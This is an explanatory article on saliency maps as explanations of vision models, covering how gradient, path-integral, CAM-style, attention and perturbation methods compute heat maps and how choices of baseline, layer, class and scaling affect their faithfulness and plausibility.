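# Saliency Maps as Explanations of Deployed Vision Models

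## What a saliency map is and whom it is shown to

A saliency map is a set of scores, one for each pixel or region of an image, meant to measure how much that part mattered to a computer vision model's output. Software usually colours the scores, red for high and blue for low, and lays them over the image as a heat map. People want these maps because a trained vision model is hard to interpret directly. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, counts 11,689,512 learned numbers in ResNet-18, a widely used image-recognition network, and hardly any of them means anything on its own.

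In a typical case from wildlife monitoring, *On Thin Ice* (Zhou, Aghakishiyeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to find harbour seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay National Park. An ecologist who uses such a model has to defend its counts, because an overcount can divert money from species at greater risk and an undercount can hide the early signs of a decline. In one photograph, the model drew a box around a patch of black ice and labelled it a seal, with a confidence of 0.58. Suppose a park manager asks why. The ecologist shows a heat map of the same photograph, because reading out millions of weights would not help, and the warm colours lie on the black ice.

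That is a partial answer. If the map is accurate, it rules out some other explanations, such as the model reacting to something next to the ice. It also gave Zhou and colleagues a reason to suggest adding training photographs of black ice with no seal on it. But the map shows only a location. The people looking at the picture came up with the idea that the model mistook the ice for a seal because dark ice resembles one.

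### From pixels to a class score

A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers. In a common format, each pixel of a grey image has a value from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and a colour image has three such grids, for red, green and blue. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the size ResNet-18 was built for, therefore contains 150,528 numbers.

A classifier is a function that takes in all those numbers and returns one number, the class score, for each of its classes ("seal", "rock", "ice"). A final step called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Gradient-based saliency maps usually explain the score rather than the probability, since the probability of "seal" can go up just because the score for "rock" went down. A detector like the one in Glacier Bay works in much the same way, but it scores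 many candidate boxes within one image, so the explanation concerns one box.

The gradient of a class score measures how much the score changes when a pixel's value changes. If the score for "seal" is 8.20 and brightening one pixel by one step raises it to 8.23, the gradient at that pixel is about 0.03. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives all 150,528 of them in a single backward pass, without testing the pixels one by one.

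*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) explains why the gradient can measure a pixel's importance, starting with a model whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels, S(I) = w·I + b. In this model, the size of each weight in w measures how much its pixel counts, and the weights are also the gradient. A deep network is very different from a weighted sum, but a weighted sum approximates it close to a particular image, just as a straight line approximates a short stretch of a curve. The weights of that approximation are the gradient at that image. A pixel with a large gradient therefore needs to change very little to move the score a lot.

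A gradient describes how the score responds to tiny changes in the image the model received. Covering the whole seal with a grey patch is a much larger change, so the gradient may not predict its effect on the score. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) adds that even the tiny change might be impossible in the real world.

Many saliency methods use layers inside the network instead of going back to the pixels, so the two main network designs matter here. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a book on models that combine vision and language, describes one of them, the convolutional network. The network slides a small grid of learned weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the numbers beneath them, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function, commonly one that sets negative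 values to zero. The output is a feature map, a grid of activations that records where in the image one learned pattern appeared. Later layers apply filters to earlier feature maps, pooling steps shrink the grids, and the final layers convert what remains into class scores.

By that stage the patterns are complex enough to tell classes apart, but the grid has become coarse. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) describes a sign-language model in which one late layer has a 14 by 14 grid, with each cell corresponding to a patch of 16 by 16 pixels. A heat map from that layer can pick out the hand but cannot separate the fingers, even if the colours look smooth on the screen.

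A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. In every layer, each patch's list takes in information from the other patches, in proportions (the attention weights) that the network computes for each image. The patches keep their positions, so an engineer can still arrange their scores in a grid and colour them. But the numbers at a position may no longer concern that part of the image, because each layer has mixed in information from other patches.

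### One image, one class

A saliency map explains a single output. Each of Simonyan and colleagues' maps is for one image and one class, so a photograph of a cat on a car bonnet has one map for "cat" and another for "car". Bhatt and colleagues call this local explanation, which concerns a model's behaviour on a specific input, whereas global explanation concerns the concepts and reasoning the model uses in general.

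A convincing saliency map makes it easy to forget the difference between explaining one prediction and describing the model in general. A heat map centred on a seal supports a claim about that seal in that photograph. It does not establish that the model recognises seals by their bodies in every photograph it will ever process. Supporting that broader claim requires examining many maps, preferably not ones chosen for their looks, and then assuming that photographs from the next glacier will resemble those already examined.

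### Faithful, plausible, useful

People often fail to distinguish whether a saliency map reflects what the model used, whether it looks right, and whether it helps anyone.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. Their paper is about language models, but its terms also apply to image models. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) gives a version for images, in which an explanation should identify all the regions that substantially influence the output and no others. A map can therefore fail by leaving out a region that mattered or by colouring one that did not, and neither mistake is visible in the map itself. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because anyone who understood the model well enough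 to judge would not need the explanation. They also doubt that any map can be perfectly faithful, since an explanation simpler than the model must lose something. They would rather ask whether a map is faithful enough for a given task or kind of input.

Plausibility is how well the map matches what a person thinks the model should have used. *EvalAttAI* (2023) notes that a common way to score it is to count the important pixels that fall inside an outline a person has drawn around the object. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) distinguish between whether a highlighted region influences the prediction and whether the highlighting makes sense to a pathologist. They hold that clinical trust requires both.

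An explanation can look plausible without being faithful to the model, as the output of an edge detector shows. Edge detection is an old image-processing technique that marks where brightness changes sharply, and it involves no trained model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared its output with saliency maps of the same photographs and found some of them strikingly similar. The outline of a bird persuades people because it is where they expect the evidence for "bird" to be, but an edge detector would draw the same outline for any classifier, including one that had learned nothing.

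A saliency map can be both faithful and implausible only if the model is doing something unreasonable. Birchfield created such a case by training a network to tell cats from automobiles after adding a white square of 5 by 5 pixels to the top left corner of every automobile picture. The square is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no proper connection to the task. The network scored 98.0% on test pictures with the marker and 63.0% on clean ones. On the marked pictures, the heat map from Grad-CAM, a popular method, always peaked in that corner. A viewer who expected it to highlight wheels and a windscreen might mistake the model's fault for a fault in the map. The drop in accuracy on clean pictures is evidence, independent of the map, that the model relied on the corner.

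On clean pictures, the Grad-CAM peak still landed in the empty corner 92% of the time. This may be right, even though it looks absurd, because a network that has learned to use the marker can also get information from its absence.

A faithful saliency map does not show that the model is sound. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) likewise cautions that a higher faithfulness score indicates that the explanation better captures the model's current decision process, but not whether that process relies on the intended evidence.

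Usefulness can vary independently of both. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text to explain a model's answers. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users come to prefer the answers with the nicer-looking explanations and so make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. A faithful explanation can also be of little use. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, points out that machine learning is good at picking up subtle patterns for which people have no name. A perfectly faithful map of such a pattern may be a scatter of pixels that resembles nothing, from which the viewer learns little.

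A plausible but unfaithful explanation can be the most harmful of these mismatches when someone acts on it. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning.

### Who asks, and what for

Bhatt and colleagues define stakeholders as people who want a model to be explainable, will use its explanations, or are affected by its decisions. For vision models, this definition covers five groups.

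| Stakeholder | Who they are | What they want from an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Those who build, train and maintain the model | To find out why it fails and what to change |
| Executives | Those who run the organisation that owns or deploys it | To meet the organisation's stated principles on AI |
| Expert users | Ecologists, doctors and others who act on its output | To decide whether to rely on an output, and to defend what they then did |
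| Affected people | Patients, defendants, anyone on the receiving end | To understand a decision, and perhaps to contest it |
| Regulators | Auditors, safety testers, official investigators | To check that the system is safe and lawful |

These are roles more than people. In *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018), Tomsett, Braines and colleagues divide the field into six roles and stress that one person can hold several. They could not quite agree on whether the doctor or the patient makes the final decision when a model advises on treatment. Their list also includes people whose data trained the model. A heat map does little for them, since it explains the output for one image and does not show whose pictures influenced the weights.

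Several stakeholders with differing interests may want the same map. In a well-known and probably apocryphal story, a neural network learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones by the weather, because the photographs of friendly tanks were all taken on a sunny day. Zednik considers how a heat map that highlighted the clouds would benefit the officers who must decide whether to fire, a court that later investigates the attack, and the tank crews. Tomsett and colleagues observe that the target of a military recognition system would like to know how to escape it, and a map of what gave the target away would help with that.

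Heat maps have three uses, whoever the audience is: checking a model, guiding its retraining, and justifying a decision. One project can involve all three. Deeper Insights' *Enhancing AI Explainability in Turtle Detection using Grad-CAM*, a case study on the British government's website, describes a detector for turtles, which are easy to confuse with debris and other sea life. The company used heat maps to identify artefacts behind wrong predictions and targeted those artefacts in further development. It also offered the maps to environmental scientists and regulators as a reason to trust the model. The account is the company's own and gives no figures.

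Checking a model requires a faithful saliency map. With an unfaithful one, an engineer may look for a shortcut the model does not use or miss one it does, and a plausible-looking map makes the miss more likely. Retraining requires both a faithful map and a pattern across many images, because new photographs of black ice are worth collecting only if the model regularly gets black ice wrong.

The pull towards plausibility is strongest when a saliency map is used for justification, because the listener usually cannot test the map and judges it by whether it looks sensible. Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018), in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, warn that a convincing map invites confirmation bias unless contrasting cases come with it. They propose building explanations in layers, with the saliency map at the bottom. For a model that recognises gorillas in wildlife photographs, the map would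 tie the explanation to the model's internal workings. The next layer would be notes identifying the highlighted parts as features of a gorilla. The last layer, which even a faithful heat map of a gorilla could not supply, would be examples showing that the model does not label pictures of humans as gorillas.

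## How saliency maps are computed

Most saliency methods start from a class score and a backward pass through the network. They differ in how far back the pass goes and how they use the gradients. If the pass reaches the pixels, the map is fine-grained and usually speckled. If it stops at a late layer, the map is a coarse grid, which software enlarges into smooth blobs.

### The plain gradient and its noise

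A colour image has three gradients at each pixel, one per colour, but a saliency map needs a single score there. Simonyan and colleagues drop the signs and take the largest of the three:

M(i, j) = max over c of |∂S/∂x(i, j, c)|

Here S is the class score and x(i, j, c) is the value of colour c in row i and column j. Dropping the sign makes sense when an object can be lighter or darker than its background, since brightening a pixel may lower the score for "ball" if the ball is dark and raise it if the ball is white. Simonyan and colleagues also averaged the maps from ten cropped and mirrored versions of each photograph, so even the earliest of these maps were somewhat smoothed.

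The maps are still noisy. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) show a map for a photograph of a gazelle, with bright specks scattered across it. They admit that the specks could be accurate, because the network might depend on scattered pixels, but they suspected that the gradient fluctuates too fast to mean much at any single point. To check, they gradually changed a photograph by an amount too small for a person to see and tracked the gradient at one pixel. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the gradient swung widely.

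Their remedy is to add random noise to the photograph, compute the gradient map, repeat this n times and average:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × the sum of M(x + noise) over n random draws

Smilkov and colleagues found that noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and that averaging over more than about 50 noisy copies changed little. The average describes how the model behaves around the photograph, which is arguably what people want to know. However, they judged their results by eye, partly by whether the highlights stayed on the object, so their evidence is mostly about plausibility. The noise also pushes some pixels outside the valid range, making them darker than black or brighter than white. *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces part of the remaining speckle, which it estimates at up to 12.62%, to these impossible images.

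### Guided backpropagation

Changing the backward pass can also give a cleaner picture. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) wanted to see which parts of an image excite a neuron in a high layer. An existing technique, the deconvolutional network or "deconvnet", gave poor pictures for their network, which had no max-pooling layers (layers that keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood).

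Their method, guided backpropagation, changes what happens at each ReLU, the function that replaces negative values with zero: ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). In ordinary backpropagation, a ReLU passes a gradient back only if its input was positive on the forward pass. The deconvnet ignores the forward input and passes back only positive signals. Guided backpropagation requires both to be positive. Three ReLUs with made-up numbers show the difference:

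| Forward input | Signal from the layer above | Plain gradient passes back | Deconvnet passes back | Guided backpropagation passes back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Repeating this rule at every layer removes most of the clutter and leaves crisp outlines, but the result is no longer the gradient of the class score, as Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the method cannot show what counted against a class, because the rule deletes negative signals.

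Guided backpropagation also does badly at telling classes apart. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, found that it gave nearly the same map for both animals, so the map does little to explain why the model said "cat". Later theoretical work found that the method partly reconstructs the input image, which would explain why its maps are sharp and why they barely change with the class. It also later failed randomisation tests.

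### From sensitivity to contribution

A gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a pixel, which differs from how much the pixel contributed. In a model that is a weighted sum, a pixel with a weight of 0.5 and a value of 100 contributes 50 to the score, while a pixel with the same weight and a value of 2 contributes 1. Both have a gradient of 0.5. Multiplying by the pixel's value restores the difference:

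score of pixel i = xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) explains gradient times input as an estimate of how much the class score would fall if a pixel were set to zero. The estimate is exact when the score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. For a deep network, it assumes that the slope at the photograph stays the same all the way to zero, which may be far from the pixel's actual value.

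Multiplying the gradients by the image also causes problems. A pixel with a value of zero always scores zero, so if zero stands for black, the map cannot highlight a black ball on a white background. Simonyan and colleagues subtracted the average training image from their photographs, so in a network like theirs, the map would instead miss pixels of average colour. Smilkov and colleagues add that a sharp edge in the photograph can produce a sharp edge in the product even when the gradients have none. Some of the sharpness people admire in these maps may therefore come from the photograph.

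### Saturation

Gradients can also vanish exactly where the model is most certain. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show this with a network that has one input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the curve is flat, so the gradient is 0, and gradient times input is 2 × 0 = 0. Both methods therefore attribute none of the output to x, even though x is the only input and increasing it from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

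Image classifiers behave similarly. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) tracks the output of a large classifier as a photograph fades in from black. The score for the correct class rises while the image is still dim and then hardly changes. At full brightness, the pixels that established the class may have small gradients, because changing any of them slightly would barely affect the score.

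Shrikumar and colleagues had already proposed a way round this, called DeepLIFT. It runs the network on both the real image and a neutral "reference" image, then shares out the difference between the two outputs, layer by layer, in proportion to how much each neuron's activation changed. This also handles a ReLU that outputs zero on the real image but not on the reference. Such a ReLU has zero gradient, but its switching off can still carry information. Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT can produce different maps for two networks that give identical outputs on every possible image, because the maps depend partly on how each network is built.

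Their own method, integrated gradients, uses ordinary gradients but collects them along a path. It starts from a baseline image x′, often plain black, and moves in a straight line to the real image x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The integral is the average gradient for pixel i as α goes from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the photograph), and the factor in front is the change in the pixel's value between the two. In the one-input example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2, where the curve slopes, and 0 over the second half, where it is flat. The average gradient is 0.5, so integrated gradients gives 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals f(2) − f(0), the whole change in the output.

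For any baseline and any network with reasonably smooth outputs, the pixel scores add up to S(x) − S(x′). This property, called completeness, lets engineers check their arithmetic, since software replaces the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of S(x) − S(x′), and they advise adding more steps if it is further off. Each step needs its own backward pass, whereas a plain gradient needs only one in total.

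Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the change in the model's output, but it doesn't determine how to divide that change among the inputs. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two inputs, min(x₁, x₂), and the inputs go from (0, 0) to (1, 3), so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients attributes the whole increase to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller input along the straight path. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, changes the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages each input's effect on the output, which gives each input one half. Both answers add up to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one over the other seems somewhat subjective.

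Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) chose integrated gradients by setting out axioms, such as that two inputs with identical roles and values must get identical scores, and arguing that it was the only path method to satisfy them. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that others later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and give four sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies within a class of methods.

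The value of this depends on whether the axioms match what the viewer wants to know. In *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)*, Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen (2026) argue that axioms give useful information about a method's behaviour. They also cite a proof that methods satisfying two common axioms, completeness and linearity, can do no better than random guessing on certain tasks, including one about spurious features.

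### Why the baseline matters

Integrated gradients estimates how much each pixel contributes to the difference between the model's score for a photograph and its score for a baseline image, so changing the baseline changes the difference being explained.

With a black baseline, the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero for a black pixel, so the pixel scores zero however the model used it. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows a map for "killer whale" that leaves out the black parts of the whale. It compares this with a medical model that takes blood sugar as an input, with a baseline of zero. A patient whose blood sugar really was zero would be in mortal danger, yet the map would give that input no importance. Similarly, in the image where the Glacier Bay detector mistook black ice for a seal, the darkest pixels would tend to score near zero against a black baseline, even if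 they caused the mistake.

Sundararajan and colleagues ask for a baseline that scores near zero and contains no signal. The second condition is needed because someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope so that it scores zero for "elephant". A map computed from that baseline could include traces of the alteration.

Several alternatives to black exist, each with its own bias:

- A blurred copy of the photograph has no blind colour, but pixels that resemble their neighbours barely change when blurred, so the map favours fine detail and edges.
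- An image of random noise is blind only where a noisy pixel happens to match the real one. Averaging over many noise images reduces this, at the cost of more computation.
- The image furthest from the photograph, pixel by pixel, has no blind spots, but it is close to a negative of the photograph and so a poor stand-in for the absence of information.

No baseline is neutral, and a reader cannot tell from a finished heat map which one the engineer chose. Anyone who presents the map should name the baseline.

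Even with a sensible baseline, the maps are often hard to read. Schut and colleagues note that strongly positive and negative scores appear side by side, even in nearly uniform parts of the image. Several variants are meant to reduce this. Guided integrated gradients bends the path to avoid stretches where the gradient fluctuates for unrelated reasons, and XRAI groups similar neighbouring pixels and ranks the groups.

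Schut and colleagues' own method replaces the straight path with many random ones, each of which changes pixels from the baseline to the photograph one batch at a time. If every batch held a single pixel and the method covered every order, the result would be the Shapley value. Computing this exactly is infeasible, because the pixels of even a 28 by 28 image have about 3.2 × 10¹⁹³⁰ possible orders. The method therefore samples orders at random and uses larger batches, which Schut and colleagues found gave very similar maps much faster. Unlike most of the variants, their method comes with a proof that it keeps eight of the axioms that integrated gradients satisfies.

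### Grad-CAM, step by step

Region-level methods avoid the pixel noise by stopping before they reach the individual pixels, usually at the last convolutional layer, where the patterns are most complex. An earlier method, class activation mapping (CAM), used this layer but worked only for networks that average each feature map to one number and compute the class scores directly from those averages. Engineers with other networks had to rebuild and retrain them, which sometimes reduced accuracy. Selvaraju and colleagues designed Grad-CAM to do the same job as CAM without retraining.

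Take VGG-16, an older image classifier whose last convolutional layer produces 512 feature maps of 14 by 14 cells. The software runs the photograph through the network, and stores the feature maps and the score for, say, "cat". It then runs a backward pass from that score, only as far as the stored maps, which gives a gradient for every cell. For each feature map k, it averages the 196 gradients into a single weight:

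αₖ = (1/Z) × the sum of ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j) over all cells

Aₖ(i, j) is the activation in row i and column j, and Z is the number of cells. A large positive weight means that, on average across the image, more of this pattern would raise the score for "cat". The software multiplies every feature map by its weight, adds the 512 results cell by cell, and sets negative totals to zero:

Grad-CAM = ReLU(α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + … + α₅₁₂A₅₁₂)

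The result is a 14 by 14 grid of scores. The last step enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph by interpolating between neighbouring cells, which produces the familiar smooth blobs.

Selvaraju and colleagues use the ReLU to keep only the evidence in favour of the class. They reason that negative cells probably belong to other classes, and found that without the ReLU the maps sometimes spread beyond the object. With the ReLU, a dark area on a Grad-CAM map can be either irrelevant to the class or evidence against it.

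Grad-CAM is much better than guided backpropagation at separating a cat from a dog in the same picture, but its map is too coarse to show the stripes that make the cat a tiger cat. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore also multiplied the two methods' maps together. The result, Guided Grad-CAM, shows fine detail within the region Grad-CAM highlights. That detail still comes from guided backpropagation, so it has the same faults.

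### What the averaging hides

Grad-CAM uses one weight for a whole feature map, even if the pattern helps the class in one place and hurts it in another. A single feature map with four cells is enough to show what can go wrong:

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Gradient | 3 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| HiResCAM | 12 | 0 | 0 | −4 |

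The average gradient is (3 + 0 + 0 − 1)/4 = 0.5, so Grad-CAM multiplies every activation by 0.5 and gives both active corners the same value, 2, although only one of them supports the class. The gradient at the bottom right is negative, so to first order, the activation there lowers the class score, and removing it would raise the score by about 4.

HiResCAM, which Draelos and Carin (2020) propose in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, skips the averaging. It multiplies each activation by its own gradient and then adds up the feature maps:

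HiResCAM(i, j) = the sum over k of ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j) × Aₖ(i, j)

The corners now score 12 and −4. This is gradient times input again, with the feature maps in place of the pixels.

LayerCAM also keeps a separate gradient for each cell, but sets negative gradients to zero before multiplying. In this example it gives 12 and 0, which looks the same as HiResCAM once the display drops the negative score. The results can differ when there are more feature maps. Suppose a second feature map has an activation of 5 and a gradient of −3 at the top left. HiResCAM adds 12 and −15 to get −3, so the corner goes dark. LayerCAM sets the −3 gradient to zero and still shows 12. It therefore marks places that contain some evidence for the class, even where the evidence against it is stronger. LayerCAM is attractive mainly because it gives usable maps from earlier layers, whose grids are finer and whose gradients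 vary more from cell to cell.

Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM at the last convolutional layer is exact for a network that ends in a single fully connected layer, which computes each class score as a weighted sum of all the cells. The gradients are then the weights themselves, so the cells of the map, plus a constant, add up to the class score. If the example above came from such a network, the score would be 12 − 4, or 8, plus the constant.

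The guarantee is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because it does not cover networks that end in several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16. In ResNets and other networks that average each feature map before the final layer, the gradient is the same in every cell of a given map, so averaging the gradients loses nothing and the two methods give identical saliency maps. Draelos and Carin had to modify a ResNet and a DenseNet to make the difference appear. The proof also applies to cells in the last convolutional layer, not to pixels. Each cell draws on a wide area of the photograph, so a highlighted cell does not prove that the evidence was in the small square beneath it.

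The HiResCAM paper reports that HiResCAM's distance from the locations the model used is always zero, but it defines those locations by the same calculation, so the figures show only how far Grad-CAM departs from HiResCAM. A more informative test had 42 crowd workers compare 250 pairs of maps. For pictures of dogs, the workers judged the Grad-CAM highlight bigger 71% of the time and the HiResCAM highlight bigger 14% of the time. For most classes, they also found Grad-CAM smoother and more focused on the object. In these networks, Grad-CAM was therefore more plausible, even though it has the weaker claim to faithfulness. Grad-CAM could also make a model's reasoning look less plausible than it was. On chest CT scans, it suggested that a model had used the heart and the body wall to detect problems in the lungs, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

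### Object detectors

After a detector scores its candidate boxes, a filtering step discards those that overlap a higher-scoring one. This step only selects boxes, so it has no useful gradient. The engineer has to find the candidate that was kept and start the backward pass from its class score. Many detectors also use separate grids to detect small and large objects, and the map should then come from the grid that produced the box.

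Because Grad-CAM averages gradients across the feature map, its map for a detector can show where similar objects are rather than explain one box. For example, a photograph might contain two seals, and a feature map with four cells might have activations of 4 at the top left and 4 at the bottom right, one for each seal. If the box being explained surrounds the top-left seal, and its score depends only on that corner, where the gradient is 4, the average gradient is 1. Grad-CAM therefore gives both seals a score of 4, although the second had no influence on the box. HiResCAM and LayerCAM give the first seal 16 and the second 0.

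The network also computes the box's coordinates as separate outputs. A map of the class score addresses why the model labeled the contents a seal. To investigate the position of one edge, the engineer has to compute a map for that edge's coordinate, which will generally differ from the class-score map.

### Vision transformers

Last-layer attention makes a saliency map from weights that a vision transformer already computes. Many of these networks represent each image patch as a list of numbers, add one extra list called the class token, and compute the class scores from the class token's final values. The attention weights in the last layer give the proportions in which the class token combines information from the patches. The method arranges these weights in a grid, usually after averaging them over the layer's attention heads (parallel sets of attention weights).

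These weights can mislead, because earlier layers have already mixed the patches' lists. Suppose an earlier layer filled position A with 20% of its own content and 80% of B's, and left B unchanged. If the class token then takes 90% of its information from position A and 10% from position B, patch A's real share is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and patch B's is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.82. Last-layer attention would highlight A, even though most of the information came from B.

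Attention rollout performs this bookkeeping across all the layers by multiplying their attention matrices together:

Rollout = Â_L × … × Â₂ × Â₁, with Â = ½(A + I)

A is a layer's table of attention weights, averaged over its heads, and L is the number of layers. The identity matrix I is included because each layer also carries every patch's existing list forward unchanged. The equal split between A and I is a convention, and *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* describes the approach as empirically motivated rather than theoretically justified. The approach tracks the proportions in which lists mix, but not what the lists contain or what the other parts of each layer do to them.

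Neither of these maps is specific to a class. The network computes its attention weights before it calculates any class score, so a photograph of a cat on a car bonnet has the same attention map whether someone asks about "cat" or "car". The map can show where information came from, but not whether that information counted for or against a class.

Gradient attention rollout makes the map depend on the chosen class, unlike ordinary rollout. For every attention weight in every layer, the software computes the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight and multiplies the two. A common version then drops the negative products, averages over the heads, and combines the layers much as ordinary rollout does. An attention link that raised the score for "cat" therefore contributes to the cat map but may contribute nothing to the car map.

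Engineers can also apply Grad-CAM to a transformer. They set the class token aside and put the patches back in their grid, so that each position in the patches' lists of numbers forms one feature map. If the class scores depend only on the class token, the patch lists that leave the last layer don't affect the scores, so their gradients are all zero. Engineers then have to use the lists from before the last exchange of information. HiResCAM works on the same grid, but its guarantee does not hold there, and it did worse than Grad-CAM in the removal tests in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*.

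That paper's model treats a breast MRI scan as a stack of flat slices. One transformer processes each slice and another combines them. Attention within a slice does not show which slice mattered, so the researchers multiplied each slice's attention map by the weight that the second transformer gave to the slice. The gradient methods did not need this correction, because they work backward from the final prediction through both transformers.

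### Models that combine vision and language

Selvaraju and colleagues pointed out early on that Grad-CAM can use the score for any output with a gradient, such as a word in a caption or the answer to a question, not just a class. Gradient maps for vision-language models still rely on this.

Some of these models turn an image and a sentence into two lists of numbers and measure how similar the lists are. This similarity replaces the class score. An engineer can write "a photograph of a seal", compute the gradient of the similarity, and produce a map with any of the methods above. The map depends on the wording, so the map for "a seal on ice" may highlight more of the ice.

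Other models generate text. They convert the image into patch lists, feed these and the user's question into a language model, and produce an answer one word or word fragment at a time. Each fragment has its own score and therefore its own map. To explain a whole answer, an engineer can add the logarithms of the fragments' probabilities and take the gradient of the total.

A fragment's score can depend on the text as well as the image. If the question is how many seals are in the photograph and the answer is "three", part of the score for "three" arises because the question calls for a number. Subtracting the score for "two" before computing the gradient removes much of that part, and the map then concerns why the model answered "three" rather than "two". Long answers have a related problem, since a language model may produce "seal" after the word "harbour" with little influence from the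 image. The heat map for "seal" will still have a brightest spot if the software scales the colours to the range of the scores.

Attention maps can also be computed for vision-language models, from the position that produces a word back to the image patches. They have the same weakness as in a classifier, because the model computes the attention before it selects the word. Many vision-language models can also draw a box around the relevant part of an image on request. The model generates this box in the same way as the answer, so the box is not a measurement of how the model arrived at the answer.

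### Hiding parts of the image

All of these methods need access to the network's internals, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually does not have. Perturbation methods need only the outputs. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) covered one part of an image at a time and recorded how the classifier's output changed. LIME, a widely used method, divides the image into patches of similar colour, hides many random combinations of them, and fits a weighted sum that predicts the score from which patches are visible. The weights become the saliency map. Perturbation methods measure the effect of a real change instead of extrapolating from a tiny one, but they may need hundreds or thousands of runs for one image. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM gave maps very similar to those from covering patches, with a small fraction of the computation.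 Sundararajan and colleagues add that LIME can still miss a saturated feature if its altered images all stay on the flat part of the curve. The result also depends on what replaces the hidden patches, since a photograph with grey holes may be unlike any image used in training.

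## The choices that turn scores into a heat map

A saliency method produces a grid of numbers. To make a heat map for a park manager, an engineer has to choose a method, a layer and a class, then decide how to treat negative scores and how to scale, filter and colour the numbers and lay them over the photograph. Toolkits have defaults for most of these steps, so an engineer can make the choices without noticing.

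### Method, layer and class

pytorch-grad-cam is an open-source toolkit whose documentation, *Advanced AI explainability for PyTorch* on PyPI, lists 19 methods. One of them, EigenCAM, finds the strongest shared pattern in a layer's feature maps without using a class score. The developers note that it has "no class discrimination, but seems to give great results". Like an attention map, it would look the same whether someone asked about the seal or the ice.

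The engineer must also choose a layer. The developers suggest the last convolutional block for a ResNet, and say that an engineer who is unsure which layer will work best can average the maps from several. The average may look better, but it doesn't show what any one layer contributed.

If the engineer names no class, the toolkit explains the highest-scoring class, according to an older version of its documentation, *Many Class Activation Map methods implemented in Pytorch* on PyPI. People may be asking about a different class. *Concepts of Saliency and Explainability in AI*, the guide to another toolkit called xaitk-saliency, gives the example of a camel that a model rates as more likely to be a horse. The default map would show the evidence for "horse", but someone who wants to know why the model missed the camel also needs the map for "camel".

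### Sign and scale

Suppose a method gives four regions of a drone photograph the following scores for "seal". The lower rows show three common ways to convert these scores to a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Dark ice | Water | Rock | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 8 | 4 | 2 | −6 |
| Set negative scores to zero, divide by the highest | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Drop the signs, divide by the highest | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
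| Stretch from the lowest score to the highest | 1 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0 |

Setting negative scores to zero hides that the snow counted heavily against "seal". Dropping the signs makes the snow look like the second-best reason for the answer. Stretching the scores across the colour scale puts the rock, which mattered little, in the middle.

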